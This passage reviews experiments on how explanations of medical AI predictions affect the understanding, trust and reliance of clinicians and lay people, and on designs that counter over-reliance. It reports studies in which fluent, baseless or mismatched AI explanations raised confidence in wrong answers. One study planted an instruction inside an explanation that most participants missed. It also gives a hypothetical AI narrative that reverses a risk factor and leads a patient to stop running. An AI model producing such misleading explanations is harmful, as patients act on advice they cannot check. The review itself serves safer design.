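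All three kinds of explanation influenced these choices and increased reported trust and understanding. Feature contributions had the strongest effects, and nearly half the participants preferred several kinds together. The revised rankings show that explanations can change how clinicians think about a patient as well as what they think of the model. But the model predicted high risk for every patient, and an expert had confirmed that the cases looked high-risk. The study can't show whether the explanations would also have drawn clinicians' attention to the wrong features when the model was mistaken.

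The two trials at the start of this section measured both opinions and accuracy, and participants' opinions were a poor guide to which format was safest. In the chest X-ray study, participants ranked text alone as the best of four kinds of assistance and heat maps alone as the worst, even though they made more mistakes with text when the AI was wrong. They also estimated that the model with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although both used the same classifier. The radiologists in the other trial rated all three formats as similarly helpful, although their accuracy was almost 10 points higher with the step-by-step explanation than with the list of five.

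## What patients and the public understand, believe and do

A patient who reads that their risk of diabetes is 26% has to understand the figure, decide how far to trust it and act on it. An explanation could help with one of these and not the others. The skin-diagnosis experiment with 623 lay people combined a separate classifier's prediction with a language model's text, but most research with the public uses only one of these. Some studies show people a classifier's output alone, and others test general advice from a language-model chatbot that has no classifier's prediction to draw on.

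### Understanding a risk

Ngai, Bradbury and Homm (2026), in *Interactive Machine Learning Interfaces for Disease Risk Prediction*, gave 15 people a diabetes-risk tool that had no language model and used an existing classifier based on clinical, demographic and genetic data. The screen showed a patient's risk beside the population average and the spread of other people's risks, with a chart of the features that had moved the patient's risk away from the average. Participants could change the patient's age, weight and smoking status and watch the estimate update.

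The researchers recruited classmates, lab-mates and relatives, most of them with a science or technology background. Everyone saw a sample patient's data and imagined it was their own. They rated how well they understood each part of the tool, and the researchers then scored their understanding from interview answers. Of the nine people in this comparison, six scored higher than their own rating on the display, and eight did on the adjustable inputs. This is weak evidence that people underestimate their understanding, because the group was tiny and the researchers may have used the scale more generously than the participants did.

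The interviews are more useful. One participant didn't know that "T2D" meant type 2 diabetes. Others couldn't tell whether the percentage was the chance of having diabetes now or of developing it later, or over how many years. A single sentence defining the risk would answer these questions, but a list of feature contributions doesn't, however well a language model words it.

The study does not quantify how much the tool changed anyone's perceived risk. Earlier research that Ngai and colleagues review suggests the effect may be small. In that research, numbers and verbal labels such as "high" had little influence on how people saw their risk, and they relied mainly on what they already believed.

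Language models can make medical text easier to follow, though measured gains in understanding are sometimes small. Alarifi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological Impact of AI-Simplified Brain MRI Reports*, randomly assigned 803 people to read either a radiologist's report on a brain scan or ChatGPT's plain-language version. The study did not test explanations of a classifier's output. Readers of the simplified version scored 5.78 out of 7 on a quiz about the report, against 5.61 for readers of the original. The difference was statistically significant but very small, partly because readers of the original already scored 80%.

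People's own ratings show a much larger benefit. *Large language models for simplifying radiology reports*, a 2026 review of 38 studies, found that lay people rated rewritten reports 87% more understandable than the originals. The two results aren't directly comparable because the studies used different reports and readers, but a developer who collected only ratings could easily overestimate how much people had learned. The review also found clinically significant errors in about 1 in 100 rewritten reports.

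**Health literacy.** Plain text might most help people who struggle to find, read and use health information. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots' advice on where to seek care, cites a national assessment in which only 12% of US adults reached the top level of health literacy. In the UK, about one person in seven would have trouble reading a medicine label. This research includes few such people. About 82% of the participants in the brain-scan trial had a degree, so its small average gain is weak evidence of how much less confident readers would benefit.

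Alarifi and colleagues found that people with higher health literacy were somewhat more anxious after reading the report (a correlation of 0.28), as were people who understood it better (0.18). Simplifying the report didn't change average anxiety. These correlations are weak and don't show that understanding causes worry, but they are evidence against the idea that patients worry mainly because they can't follow the jargon.

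### Trust in an explained result

In 2021, the year before ChatGPT's release, Woodcock, Mittelstadt and colleagues, in *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust*, showed 750 healthy people a video of a chatbot questioning someone with head pain. The chatbot diagnosed either migraine or temporal arteritis, a rare inflammation of arteries in the head. It then ended in one of four ways, worded here for temporal arteritis:

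- It named the symptoms behind the diagnosis, which were severe pain in the temples and a painful scalp and jaw.
- It stated that 8,217 people with the same symptoms had received this diagnosis.
- It gave a counterfactual: without the scalp and jaw pain, it would have suggested migraine.
- It gave no explanation.

The researchers wrote the explanations with a doctor's advice, and the experiment used no working classifier or language model. They chose a large number of past cases because smaller numbers had made the AI seem less advanced to people in a pilot.

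The type of explanation made no significant difference to trust, either for migraine (p = 0.65) or for temporal arteritis (p = 0.09). The paper's results don't support its abstract's claim that explanations produced significantly different levels of trust where people needed more information. The disease mattered more, with responses to the two diagnoses differing significantly in three of the four groups, including the group that got no explanation. On average, people found the migraine diagnosis easier to understand. But when the chatbot named symptoms or past cases, they put slightly more faith in the temporal arteritis diagnosis, which they were less able to check.

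Every diagnosis in the videos fitted the symptoms, so the experiment couldn't show whether any explanation helped people spot a wrong diagnosis. The results suggest that explaining why a diagnosis fits doesn't convey how urgent it is. Only 20% of people shown a diagnosis of temporal arteritis considered it very serious, although it can cause blindness without prompt treatment.

Newer experiments have found that wording and labels can change trust. In *Perceived communication quality of a standardized neuroradiology report following AI-based simplification*, a 2026 trial, people who didn't know that AI was involved gave higher trust ratings to a simplified scan report than to the original, though the paper cautions that they may have been responding to how easy the text was to read. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, from 2024, people rated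 the same advice as slightly less reliable and slightly less empathic when its label led them to believe that an AI, or a doctor working with one, had written it.

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, studied whether people's trust in an image classifier matches its accuracy. They showed 15 predictions about skin lesions to 418 people in the UK. Each prediction came with a melanoma score, a heat map and a reliability score that fell when the image was unlike those the classifier had learned from. The study did not use a language model. Trust averaged 70 out of 100. Showing participants examples of confident or uncertain predictions beforehand made little difference to how well their trust matched the classifier's accuracy.

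Ventura and colleagues found no evidence that participants' trust became better matched to accuracy with experience, but their statistical models of this change didn't produce reliable results, so the question is still open. Participants also never learned the correct diagnoses, so they would have had difficulty improving. Someone using a diabetes-risk app has a similar problem, since it may take years to find out whether they develop the disease.

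People can compare a prediction with their own beliefs. In the study by Ngai and colleagues, one participant lowered the sample patient's weight, saw the predicted risk go up and trusted the tool less. That doubt was reasonable, because the tool had changed the weight without changing cholesterol and other linked measurements. But people who judge a tool by whether it agrees with them will also distrust correct results that surprise them and trust wrong results that match their expectations.

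### Accurate and doubtful answers that read alike

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested whether lay readers could tell good medical answers from poor ones. The study, published in NEJM AI in 2025, concerns general chatbot advice. The researchers had GPT-3, an early language model, answer 150 questions that patients had sent to doctors on the website HealthTap. Four physicians assessed each answer, and the researchers classed 56% as high accuracy and 44% as low.

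In the main experiment, 96 people each read ten questions with answers, without knowing who or what had written them.

| Readers' judgement | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI answers | Low-accuracy AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1–5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

The important comparison is between the last two columns. If a reader saw the AI's answers in their original proportions, 56% high accuracy and 44% low, and kept only those that seemed valid, about 58% of the kept answers would be high accuracy, barely more than if they had kept them all.

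However, "low accuracy" answers weren't always wrong. An answer could be put in that group if three physicians marked it "maybe" accurate and the fourth marked it accurate, so readers who accepted it weren't necessarily making a mistake. The doctors' answers were also a weak comparison, because they were brief online replies, some of them garbled, and readers found them harder to understand than the AI's. The differences in willingness to follow the advice weren't significant, and participants were only imagining themselves as the patient.

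The result probably applies fairly well to explanations that a language model writes without access to the classifier's workings, because lay readers also judge those short, fluent medical texts mostly by how they sound. Patients using a risk app can at least compare any test results in the text with their own, which would reveal a wrong glucose value but not a wrong reason for the prediction.

### From stated intentions to decisions

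Ngai and colleagues asked participants whether the diabetes tool had made them consider any changes. Several complained that it gave them nothing to act on. One said they had learned only that they should look into the subject more, and another said advice about sugar or diet would have been more relevant than a control for age. Participants expressed these attitudes straight after looking at someone else's data. The study didn't measure behaviour, so it can't show whether such a tool leads anyone to lose weight or book a blood test.

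Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed people about general health advice from chatbots. Of 63 people who had used chatbots for health information, 30 said they had followed the advice and 12 said they had checked it against another source. Users of search engines and health websites were more likely to do both.

An Oxford trial published in Nature Medicine in 2026 provides stronger evidence on decisions. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 UK participants medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a student who develops a terrible headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three chatbots or, as a control, whatever they would normally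 use at home, mostly search engines and trusted sites such as the NHS website. The chatbots gave general advice, with no separate classifier.

| Language model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Named one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right level of care when given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
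| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

People using these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

### Where the information went missing

The models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given the whole scenario, but only about 69% of the time in conversation with participants. The participants' own final answers included a relevant condition even less often, by at least another 34 percentage points.

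Much of the earlier loss occurred because people left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of those users added more symptoms later. One person whose scenario described gallstones didn't mention where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

The models made mistakes too. Two people described symptoms of a bleed around the brain to GPT-4o in similar terms, including a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to get emergency care and advised the other to lie down in a dark room. A doctor would have asked how the headache started, and should have worried about the other symptoms regardless.

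*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that most tests miss this problem because they begin after someone has put the patient's complaint into clear words. Clinicians ordinarily do this when they take a history. The paper cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis made after reading the referral letter and taking a history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

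Participants sometimes left the right condition out of their final lists even when the chatbot had suggested it. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants' final lists averaged 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the chatbot's suggestions. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

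The gap between 95% and 34.5% is for naming conditions, and it overstates how badly users did at deciding what to do. Even when given the full scenario, the models chose the right level of care only 56.3% of the time on average, so perfect communication would still have left many people with the wrong advice. The trial used models from 2024. Newer ones may ask better questions, but their advice on urgency can still be poor. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites an evaluation of ChatGPT Health in which the chatbot directed more than half of emergencies to care within 24–48 hours instead of the emergency department.

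A risk app that takes test results from a form or a medical record should lose less of the user's information than was lost in the Oxford trial, because the software requests every feature the classifier needs. Information would again be lost if people had to describe their health in a chat. The Oxford result is more relevant to how people use the app's output. They still have to pick the important point from several sentences and act on it, although one risk figure with one recommended next step should be easier to use than a list of possible diseases. The size of the loss in the trial is therefore a poor guide to the loss with such an app, but the trial does show that testing the software alone isn't enough.

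### Rejecting good advice

Lay people don't always defer to software. *Technology-supported self-triage decision making* reports a randomised trial in which people decided what level of care a case needed, then decided again after consulting either ChatGPT or the symptom checker Ada. Accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada but didn't improve with ChatGPT (54.8% before, 54.2% after).

Ada's users gained less from it than they could have. When they started with a wrong answer and Ada gave the right one, they switched to it in only 63 of 170 cases (37%). When they started with the right answer and Ada gave a wrong one, they kept their own in 21 of 29 cases (72%) and dropped it in the other 8. Their net gain was 55 right answers, but it would have been 141 if they had followed Ada in all of these cases.

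This is the reverse of the loan-application experiment, where people given explanations usually gave up a correct answer when the AI was wrong. One likely reason is that keeping a wrong answer often felt safe. Participants were worst at recognising cases that needed no medical care, getting 13.1% of them right before using Ada and 36.9% after. Someone who wrongly accepts advice to stay at home could miss a serious illness. Ignoring that advice may waste patients' and clinics' time, but it is usually less dangerous than ignoring a warning to seek help.

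The result is relevant to risk apps because a dedicated symptom checker is more like a separate classifier than a general chatbot is. The trial compared whole tools, so it can't show whether explanations would reduce under-reliance.

Some reluctance to follow a symptom checker is also sensible when people don't know how accurate it is. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of decisions about where to seek care. Lay people were right 47.3–62.4% of the time, language models 57.8–76.0%, and symptom checkers 11.5–90.0%, so following a symptom checker could be much better or much worse than relying on one's own judgement.

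## Why explanatory text raises confidence, and designs that counter it

In several of the experiments described so far, people followed an AI's wrong answers more often when the answers came with explanatory text. In the skin-diagnosis study, for example, wrong advice lowered lay people's accuracy by 21.1 points with an explanation and by 14.6 without one. Researchers have proposed several causes, and each calls for a different remedy.

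### Fluency, reasons and effort

Readers may take fluent text as a sign of competence. A person who writes clearly about blood glucose usually knows something about it, so a reader who can't judge the medical content may judge the writing instead. This shortcut fails with a language model, because its wrong answers are as well written as its right ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) warns that the qualities that make an explanation clear and convincing to lay people may also lead to over-reliance.

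Giving a reason may also raise confidence, whatever the reason is. In a 1978 experiment, the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues had people ask to jump the queue for a photocopier. "Because I have to make copies" worked about as well as a real reason, as long as the favour was small. A sentence beginning "your risk is 26% because" might work in the same way.

People may also over-rely on AI because checking its answers takes effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh this effort against the likely benefit. If checking an explanation takes as much work as solving the problem, many people will skip it and accept the answer. On this account, over-reliance is partly a choice, and people would check more if checking were easier.

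These causes can operate together, and few experiments separate them. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) came closer than most to separating them by presenting feature contributions in different formats. The study analysed the decisions of 283 people who predicted whether university students would graduate or drop out. Participants first answered alone, then saw the AI's prediction and gave a final answer.

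Among people with no experience of AI, a text explanation multiplied the odds of switching to the AI's answer by 6.5 compared with no explanation, and a bar chart of the contributions multiplied them by 4.9. Both estimates are very uncertain (the plausible range for text is 2.0 to 21.7), so text may be no more persuasive than the chart. If a chart with no prose has a similar effect, fluent writing can't be the only reason people switch.

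These inexperienced participants switched to the AI's answer in 76.7% of cases when it was right and they were wrong, and in 73.3% when it was wrong and they were right. The text therefore persuaded them without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. People with experience of AI did somewhat better, switching in 51.1% of cases when the AI was right and 36.9% when it was wrong.

Spillner and colleagues also hid an instruction in one explanation telling participants to choose the wrong option, and 87% missed it. But the instruction was in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first answer, and participants generally spent about half as long on their final decision when the AI agreed with them. They also took four times as long with a text explanation as with none, so they weren't simply ignoring the text. Many seem to read an explanation closely only when it contradicts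 them, and even then reading it takes less effort than checking whether it is right.

More text can raise people's confidence even when they keep the same answer. In a preliminary study, Kim and colleagues had 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT, then try again with follow-up prompts, such as a request to explain step by step. In 47 comparisons, confidence rose 19 times and fell 8 times. People switched from a wrong answer to a right one only 3 times and kept their original answer the rest of the time.

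### Explanations with no basis

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, tested explanations that had nothing to do with the prediction. Eighty people heard clips of ten old Eurovision Song Contest entries, read the lyrics and decided whether each song had come first or last. They then saw answers from a supposed AI, which the researchers had rigged to be right half the time, and they could change their own answers.

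Half the participants saw an explanation by ChatGPT with each of the AI's answers. The researchers had picked a line of the lyrics at random and told ChatGPT that this line had influenced the prediction most. This was an extreme case of explanation without access, because both the prediction and the cause ChatGPT was given for it were made up.

People who saw these explanations reported more trust in the AI than people who saw only its answers, with median scores of −0.22 and −0.55 on a scale from −2 to 2. But both groups switched to the AI's answer equally often, in about 8% of the cases where its answer differed from theirs. Seven people with explanations switched at least once, compared with ten without.

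None of these differences was statistically significant, and only 31 people completed the trust questionnaire, so the experiment is only a hint that baseless text can improve people's opinion of a system without changing what they do. It is clearer that people failed to notice the explanations were baseless. Some texts mentioned the singer's delivery, although participants knew that the AI had only the artist's name, the country and the lyrics. Nobody remarked on this, and of the 23 people who commented on the explanations' plausibility, only two called them implausible.

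A reason seems to need some surface plausibility. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) found that explanations didn't raise reported trust in any condition, and that random ones lowered it for a classifier that was right 76% of the time. Language models rarely produce explanations that look random, so readers seldom have this reason to doubt them.

### A narrative written for a different case

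In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether narratives help readers judge a prediction. A model forecast one French household's weekly electricity use, and software computed SHAP values for each forecast. Two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, turned the values into short narratives. The researchers then had the same two models act as the readers and judge the forecasts as someone with limited knowledge of machine learning would.

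| Task | Correct without the narrative | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| Judge how large the forecast's error is | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task, in the experiment with mismatched narratives | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how the forecast changes when inputs change | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Judge the error after studying five earlier weeks | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise a reliable forecast | 95.0% | 98.3% |
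| Recognise an unreliable forecast | 30.0% | 15.0% |

The narratives made no significant difference in the first four rows, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate benefit. The results are also noisy. In the first two rows, judges given the narrative apparently received the same information in both experiments, yet they scored 39.2% in one and 47.9% in the other.

In the second experiment, some judges received a narrative written for a different week. Average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 with no narrative, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the wrong one. Both increases were small, and the increase with the wrong narrative was of borderline statistical significance (p = 0.051). Confidence did not differ significantly between judges who received the right narrative and those who received the wrong one.

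Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of text, rather than its content, raised confidence. But their prompt asked how much confidence the forecast deserved and included the model's usual error. According to one published narrative, readers could "reasonably trust the prediction" within about 25 kilowatt-hours, but the household used 33 more than forecast. A narrative for another week would contain similar reassurance, most of which would seem to apply just as well. The judges may therefore have responded to information in the text about the model in general.

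The last two rows of the table come from a test with out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the data the model learned from. The researchers replaced the record of recent electricity use with implausible figures, very low in winter and very high in summer. The SHAP values correctly described how the model had used these figures, and the narratives made them sound sensible. With a narrative, the judges called 85% of these forecasts reliable, up from 70% without one. They also accepted slightly more of the normal forecasts, so the text seems to have made them more accepting in general.

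A health app could fail in the same way. Suppose the patient with a glucose level of 118 mg/dL enters it as 6.5, the equivalent in mmol/L, and the app reads it as 6.5 mg/dL, which would be fatal. The classifier might return a low risk, and a faithful narrative would list the patient's low glucose as a factor that reduced the risk.

This remains a hypothesis about patients, because the judges were language models and the subject was electricity. People might notice an absurd number that a language model missed, or they might find the text even more reassuring.

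### Making the reader decide first

If people accept an answer because they haven't thought about the problem, a tool can make them think before it shows the answer. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested such designs, which they called cognitive forcing functions. One asked people to decide before seeing the AI's recommendation, another made them wait for it, and a third showed it only on request.

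According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, these designs reduced over-reliance, but they also made people follow the AI's correct advice less often. People performed best with the designs they liked and trusted least. This is a practical problem for an app, because users can delete it if they dislike or distrust it.

Later results conflict. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) gave 298 people the student-dropout task with a simulated AI that was right in 11 of 15 cases. Half saw the AI's answer immediately, and half made their own decision before seeing it. Deciding first increased over-reliance, raising the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer by a factor of about 1.6 (p = 0.001). It also lengthened the average session from 13.8 to 16.4 minutes.

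The researchers suggest that people who had already worked on a case were more open to the AI's view of it. But commitment to a first answer could also make people less open. In their 2025 analysis, people who had spent longer on their first answer were less likely to give it up. Neither effect depends on whether the AI is right, so the overall result may vary from task to task. Spillner and colleagues cite an experiment in which veterinary radiologists agreed with an AI less often when they decided first. In the skin-diagnosis study, deciding first made no significant difference to final accuracy.

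The 2026 experiment also gives a reason not to rely on trust ratings when choosing a design. Explanations raised reported trust when people made their own decision before seeing the AI's answer (from 3.20 to 3.34 out of 5), but lowered it when they saw the answer immediately (from 3.25 to 3.09). The correlation between reported trust and how often people agreed with the AI was only 0.25.

Deciding before seeing the prediction makes more sense for a doctor, who can form an opinion from the patient's record, than for a patient. A patient asked to guess their risk of diabetes before seeing the classifier's 26% has little to base a guess on, and a bad guess gives them nothing useful to compare with that figure.

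### Showing uncertainty

A display of uncertainty lets the reader see which predictions deserve more doubt. The 26% is already a probability, but it doesn't show how much data the classifier had on similar patients. An estimate based on thousands of similar records is more dependable than the same figure based on a dozen.

*Who Should I Trust* (2023) tested designs that estimated how likely the person and the AI each were to be right about a case. One design displayed both estimates, and two others used them to adapt the workflow or the AI's recommendation. Taken together, the designs reduced over-trust without causing under-trust and improved decisions, which is a better result than most remedies have achieved.

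The method needs an estimate of how well a person judges each kind of case. A hospital might be able to get this from a doctor's long record of past decisions, but an app has no such record for a new user. If the app assumed that patients are usually worse than the classifier at estimating their own risk, it would advise nearly all of them to follow the classifier, including those for whom the classifier was wrong.

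People can also use the display as a shortcut. One participant reported deciding immediately whenever their own answer matched the AI's. But matching answers are good evidence only if the person and the AI tend to make different mistakes.

The evidence on simpler confidence scores is mixed. Kim and colleagues and Spillner and colleagues review earlier studies in which such information sometimes helped, sometimes didn't, and sometimes even increased over-reliance. In the skin-diagnosis study, wrong advice still made lay people less accurate when they saw only the prediction and the classifier's confidence. A classifier can also report high confidence in a wrong prediction, especially for inputs unlike its training data.

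### A separate warning for unusual inputs

Lukassen and colleagues suggest a warning that doesn't depend on the language model. Ordinary software would compare a person's data with the training data and flag values outside the usual range. They recommend showing the warning before the narrative so that fluent text doesn't obscure it. The reliability score in the skin-lesion study by Ventura and colleagues was a similar signal.

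In the example with the wrong unit, the app would stop at a glucose level of 6.5 mg/dL and ask the patient to check it. The request could be a fixed sentence, which can't reinterpret the number as good news. The patient would only need to compare one number with a laboratory report, rather than evaluate a medical argument.

Lukassen and colleagues did not test the idea, so its effect on readers is unknown. Its main cost is false alarms. Suppose an app checks 20 features and flags any value outside the range that covers 99% of the training data. If the features were independent, the share of ordinary users who got at least one warning would be

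$$1 - 0.99^{20} \approx 18\%$$

Health measurements tend to be correlated, so the real share would probably be lower, but people who see frequent warnings may learn to ignore them. Wider limits would produce fewer false alarms but miss more real problems. Checking one feature at a time also misses unusual combinations of individually possible values, such as a very high BMI with a tiny waist.

People from groups with few records in the training data would also see the warnings more often. This is appropriate if the classifier is less reliable for them, but the tool would still be less useful to them. Warnings of this kind cannot catch a mistake about a patient whose data look normal.

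### Sources and visible contradictions

Links to sources let readers check a claim against something other than the model's own text. In their main experiment, Kim and colleagues asked 308 US adults eight difficult general-knowledge questions, each with two possible answers. Participants saw a fictional chatbot's response to each question, and half of the responses were right. A response could include an explanation, three links, both or neither.

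| Response | Agreed when the chatbot was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Correct answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column averages the results for right and wrong responses. The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so participants given only an answer agreed with it more often when it was wrong.

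Explanations made people more likely to agree with answers, whether right or wrong. Sources made people more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones, but people shown sources alone still accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers.

When the chatbot was wrong, adding sources without an explanation raised the average time people took from 0.89 to 1.39 minutes. Most people (189 of 308) never clicked a link. When the chatbot was wrong, people who clicked got 37.0% of answers right, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't, though the people who clicked may have been more careful anyway.

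Links to sources also raised people's confidence in the answers they gave after wrong advice, from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7. Several participants wrote that the presence of sources alone made a response more credible. Links therefore reassure readers who never open them, without protecting those readers from wrong advice.

Health predictions are harder to check against sources than a claim such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, because no web page states whether a particular patient has diabetes. References can support only the general link between a feature and the disease, as in the diabetes chatbot tested by Samimi and colleagues. Sources can still help a patient catch false medical claims, such as a wrong normal range for glucose.

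Kim and colleagues also looked at explanations that contradicted themselves. One paired the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil with populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contained a contradiction and 83.3% when it didn't.

The contradictions arose naturally in only three of the twelve wrong explanations, so other differences between the questions could account for some of the gap. If the effect is real, a tool could highlight contradictions, or show when a language model gives different reasons for the same prediction on different runs. Editing a narrative to read more smoothly, by contrast, might remove a useful warning. A consistent explanation can still be wrong, and patients may miss a contradiction that takes medical knowledge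 to see.

### Arguments for the opposite conclusion

A language model prompted to justify a "high risk" rating will normally generate reasons for high risk. Designers could also have it generate the best case for "low risk" and show both. Readers would then see that the model can generate reasons for either rating, and might look more closely at the evidence.

Lukassen and colleagues list such devil's-advocate and dissenting explanations among the promising designs from earlier research, but did not test them. Herrewijnen and colleagues propose a similar design that presents evidence for and against each diagnosis. In the loan-application experiment, participants received a weaker version, prompts to compare the AI's reasons with their own. The prompts barely helped them keep a right answer when the AI's advice was wrong.

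Opposing arguments could do harm if the reader can't judge them. Suppose a classifier is right in 75 cases out of 100. Patients who followed it would be right 75 times, but if two equally fluent texts left them choosing at random, they would be right only about 50 times. A doctor who knows which argument fits the patient's history is more likely to benefit. The extra text takes time for both doctors and patients to read, and a persuasive argument for "low risk" could discourage someone from having a test they need.

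### General warnings

A general warning is meant to lower trust in the whole system. Many chatbots display one, such as "AI can make mistakes". *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) compared that notice with a more detailed warning in an experiment with 500 US adults.

Participants who got the detailed version read a series of cards about the risks of language models, each with an example of a flawed health conversation. Everyone then viewed the same five health conversations and answered questions about trust. Trust in chatbots for health information averaged 2.73 out of 5 after the cards and 3.13 after the short notice alone. Cards that focused on health risks lowered trust more than cards about risks in general. Explaining why language models make mistakes had no clear additional effect.

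The cards didn't make people surer about when to rely on a chatbot. Their average confidence in that decision was 3.85 out of 5 with the cards and 3.97 with the short notice, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In written comments, many people said they would check important information but rarely mentioned what they would check or how.

The effects also depended on what people already knew about language models. With only the short notice, those who knew least trusted the models most and were most confident about when to use them. The cards brought their trust closer to that of better-informed people, which was probably an improvement. But only the better-informed participants became more confident about when to rely on a chatbot.

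Zhou and colleagues did not measure whether people followed good advice and rejected bad advice. They also had no group without a notice, so they could not test whether "AI can make mistakes" has an effect by itself. A general warning gives a patient no more reason to doubt a risk estimate of 26% when it is wrong than when it is right, so it will probably lead people to reject good advice too.

### When explanations make checking cheap

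Experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues show that explanations don't always increase over-reliance. Across five studies, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people over-relied equally with and without an explanation. In harder mazes, which took much more work to solve alone, explanations reduced over-reliance, especially when they were easier to follow. People also over-relied less when a correct answer earned them more money.

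These results support the effort account of over-reliance. A simplified version of the argument is that checking is worthwhile when

$$p \times d \times B > c$$

where $p$ is the chance that the AI is wrong, $d$ is the chance that checking would reveal the mistake, $B$ is the benefit of avoiding it and $c$ is the cost of checking. In a hard maze, a clear explanation lowers $c$, and $d$ is high because anyone can trace a route and see whether it hits a wall.

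By contrast, a patient who reads that glucose raised the risk and exercise lowered it learns almost nothing about whether the prediction is right, even though the benefit of avoiding a mistake may be enormous. Suppose the classifier is wrong for one patient in four. If a careful reading exposed 2% of its mistakes, patients would catch one mistake in every 200 readings. If a doctor with the full record could expose 40%, the doctor would catch one in every 10. Making the text shorter or clearer lowers $c$ for the patient but doesn't change $d$.

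*Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) tested a workflow that divided a complex task into steps so that people could check the AI's work as they went. The workflow's benefit depended on how accurately people judged the intermediate steps. Dividing a medical explanation into smaller claims would likewise do little for a patient who can't assess any of them.

It is better to offer patients checks that need no medical training. The app can show the values and units it used, so the patient can compare them with a laboratory report. It can ask about conditions and treatments that the classifier ignores, such as pregnancy or steroid tablets, and advise seeing a doctor if any apply. For diabetes, the most informative check is a blood test, which the app can help the patient arrange.

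A blood test corrects a wrong prediction only if the patient takes it. Someone whom the classifier wrongly labels low-risk, and who reads a reassuring explanation of that label, has the least reason to book one. An app could address this by recommending tests to people with symptoms or well-established risk factors whatever the classifier predicts, though this would mean more tests for people who turn out to be healthy.

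## Who answers for a misleading explanation

None of these designs will stop every misleading explanation, and when one causes harm, someone has to work out what went wrong. Suppose the patient with a 26% risk of diabetes gets the estimate through a hospital's app. One company developed the classifier, another provides the language model, and the hospital's software team connected the two. The contributions are the same as before, with +13 for glucose, +7 for BMI and −4 for physical activity. But the narrative includes this sentence:

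> Your regular running also raised your estimated risk, because hard exercise can push blood glucose up.

Intense exercise can briefly raise blood glucose, so the sentence sounds informed. A doctor glances at the message and approves it. The patient has the recommended blood test, which finds diabetes, so the classifier's warning was right. But the patient also gives up running, which would have helped control the disease, and doesn't tell the doctor for eight months.

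### Who controlled each step

| Party | What it controlled | Its part in the error |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier developer | Training data, features, the prediction and its contributions | None, since both were correct |
| Language-model provider | How the model behaves and when a new version replaces it | Supplied a model that sometimes reverses signs |
| Hospital | Choice of language model, prompt, checks and display | Released the text without comparing it with the contributions |
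| Doctor | Whether to approve the message | Approved it without checking the direction for activity |
| Patient | What to do next | Stopped running, with no way of seeing the −4 |

The hospital was in the best position to prevent the error. Its software held both the −4 and the finished text, and a checking loop like the one He and Martens built could have compared them. The language-model provider could make such errors rarer, but it had no say in how the hospital used the output.

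Small changes to the story would shift the responsibility. If the classifier developer had sold the hospital a finished product with narratives included, the developer should have done the checking. If the language-model provider had replaced the model without notice after the hospital tested it, the provider would bear more of the blame. And if the app had displayed "activity: −4" beside the sentence about running, the doctor would have less excuse.

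### The records needed to find the fault

An investigator can locate the error by comparing what went into each step with what came out:

1. Run the saved version of the classifier on the patient's recorded values and units, and see whether it returns 26%.
2. Recompute the contributions with the same method and comparison population.
3. Compare the contributions with the saved prompt, since a formatting bug could have dropped the minus sign.
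4. Compare the prompt with the language model's reply.
5. Compare the reply with the text the patient saw, since a later edit could have changed it.

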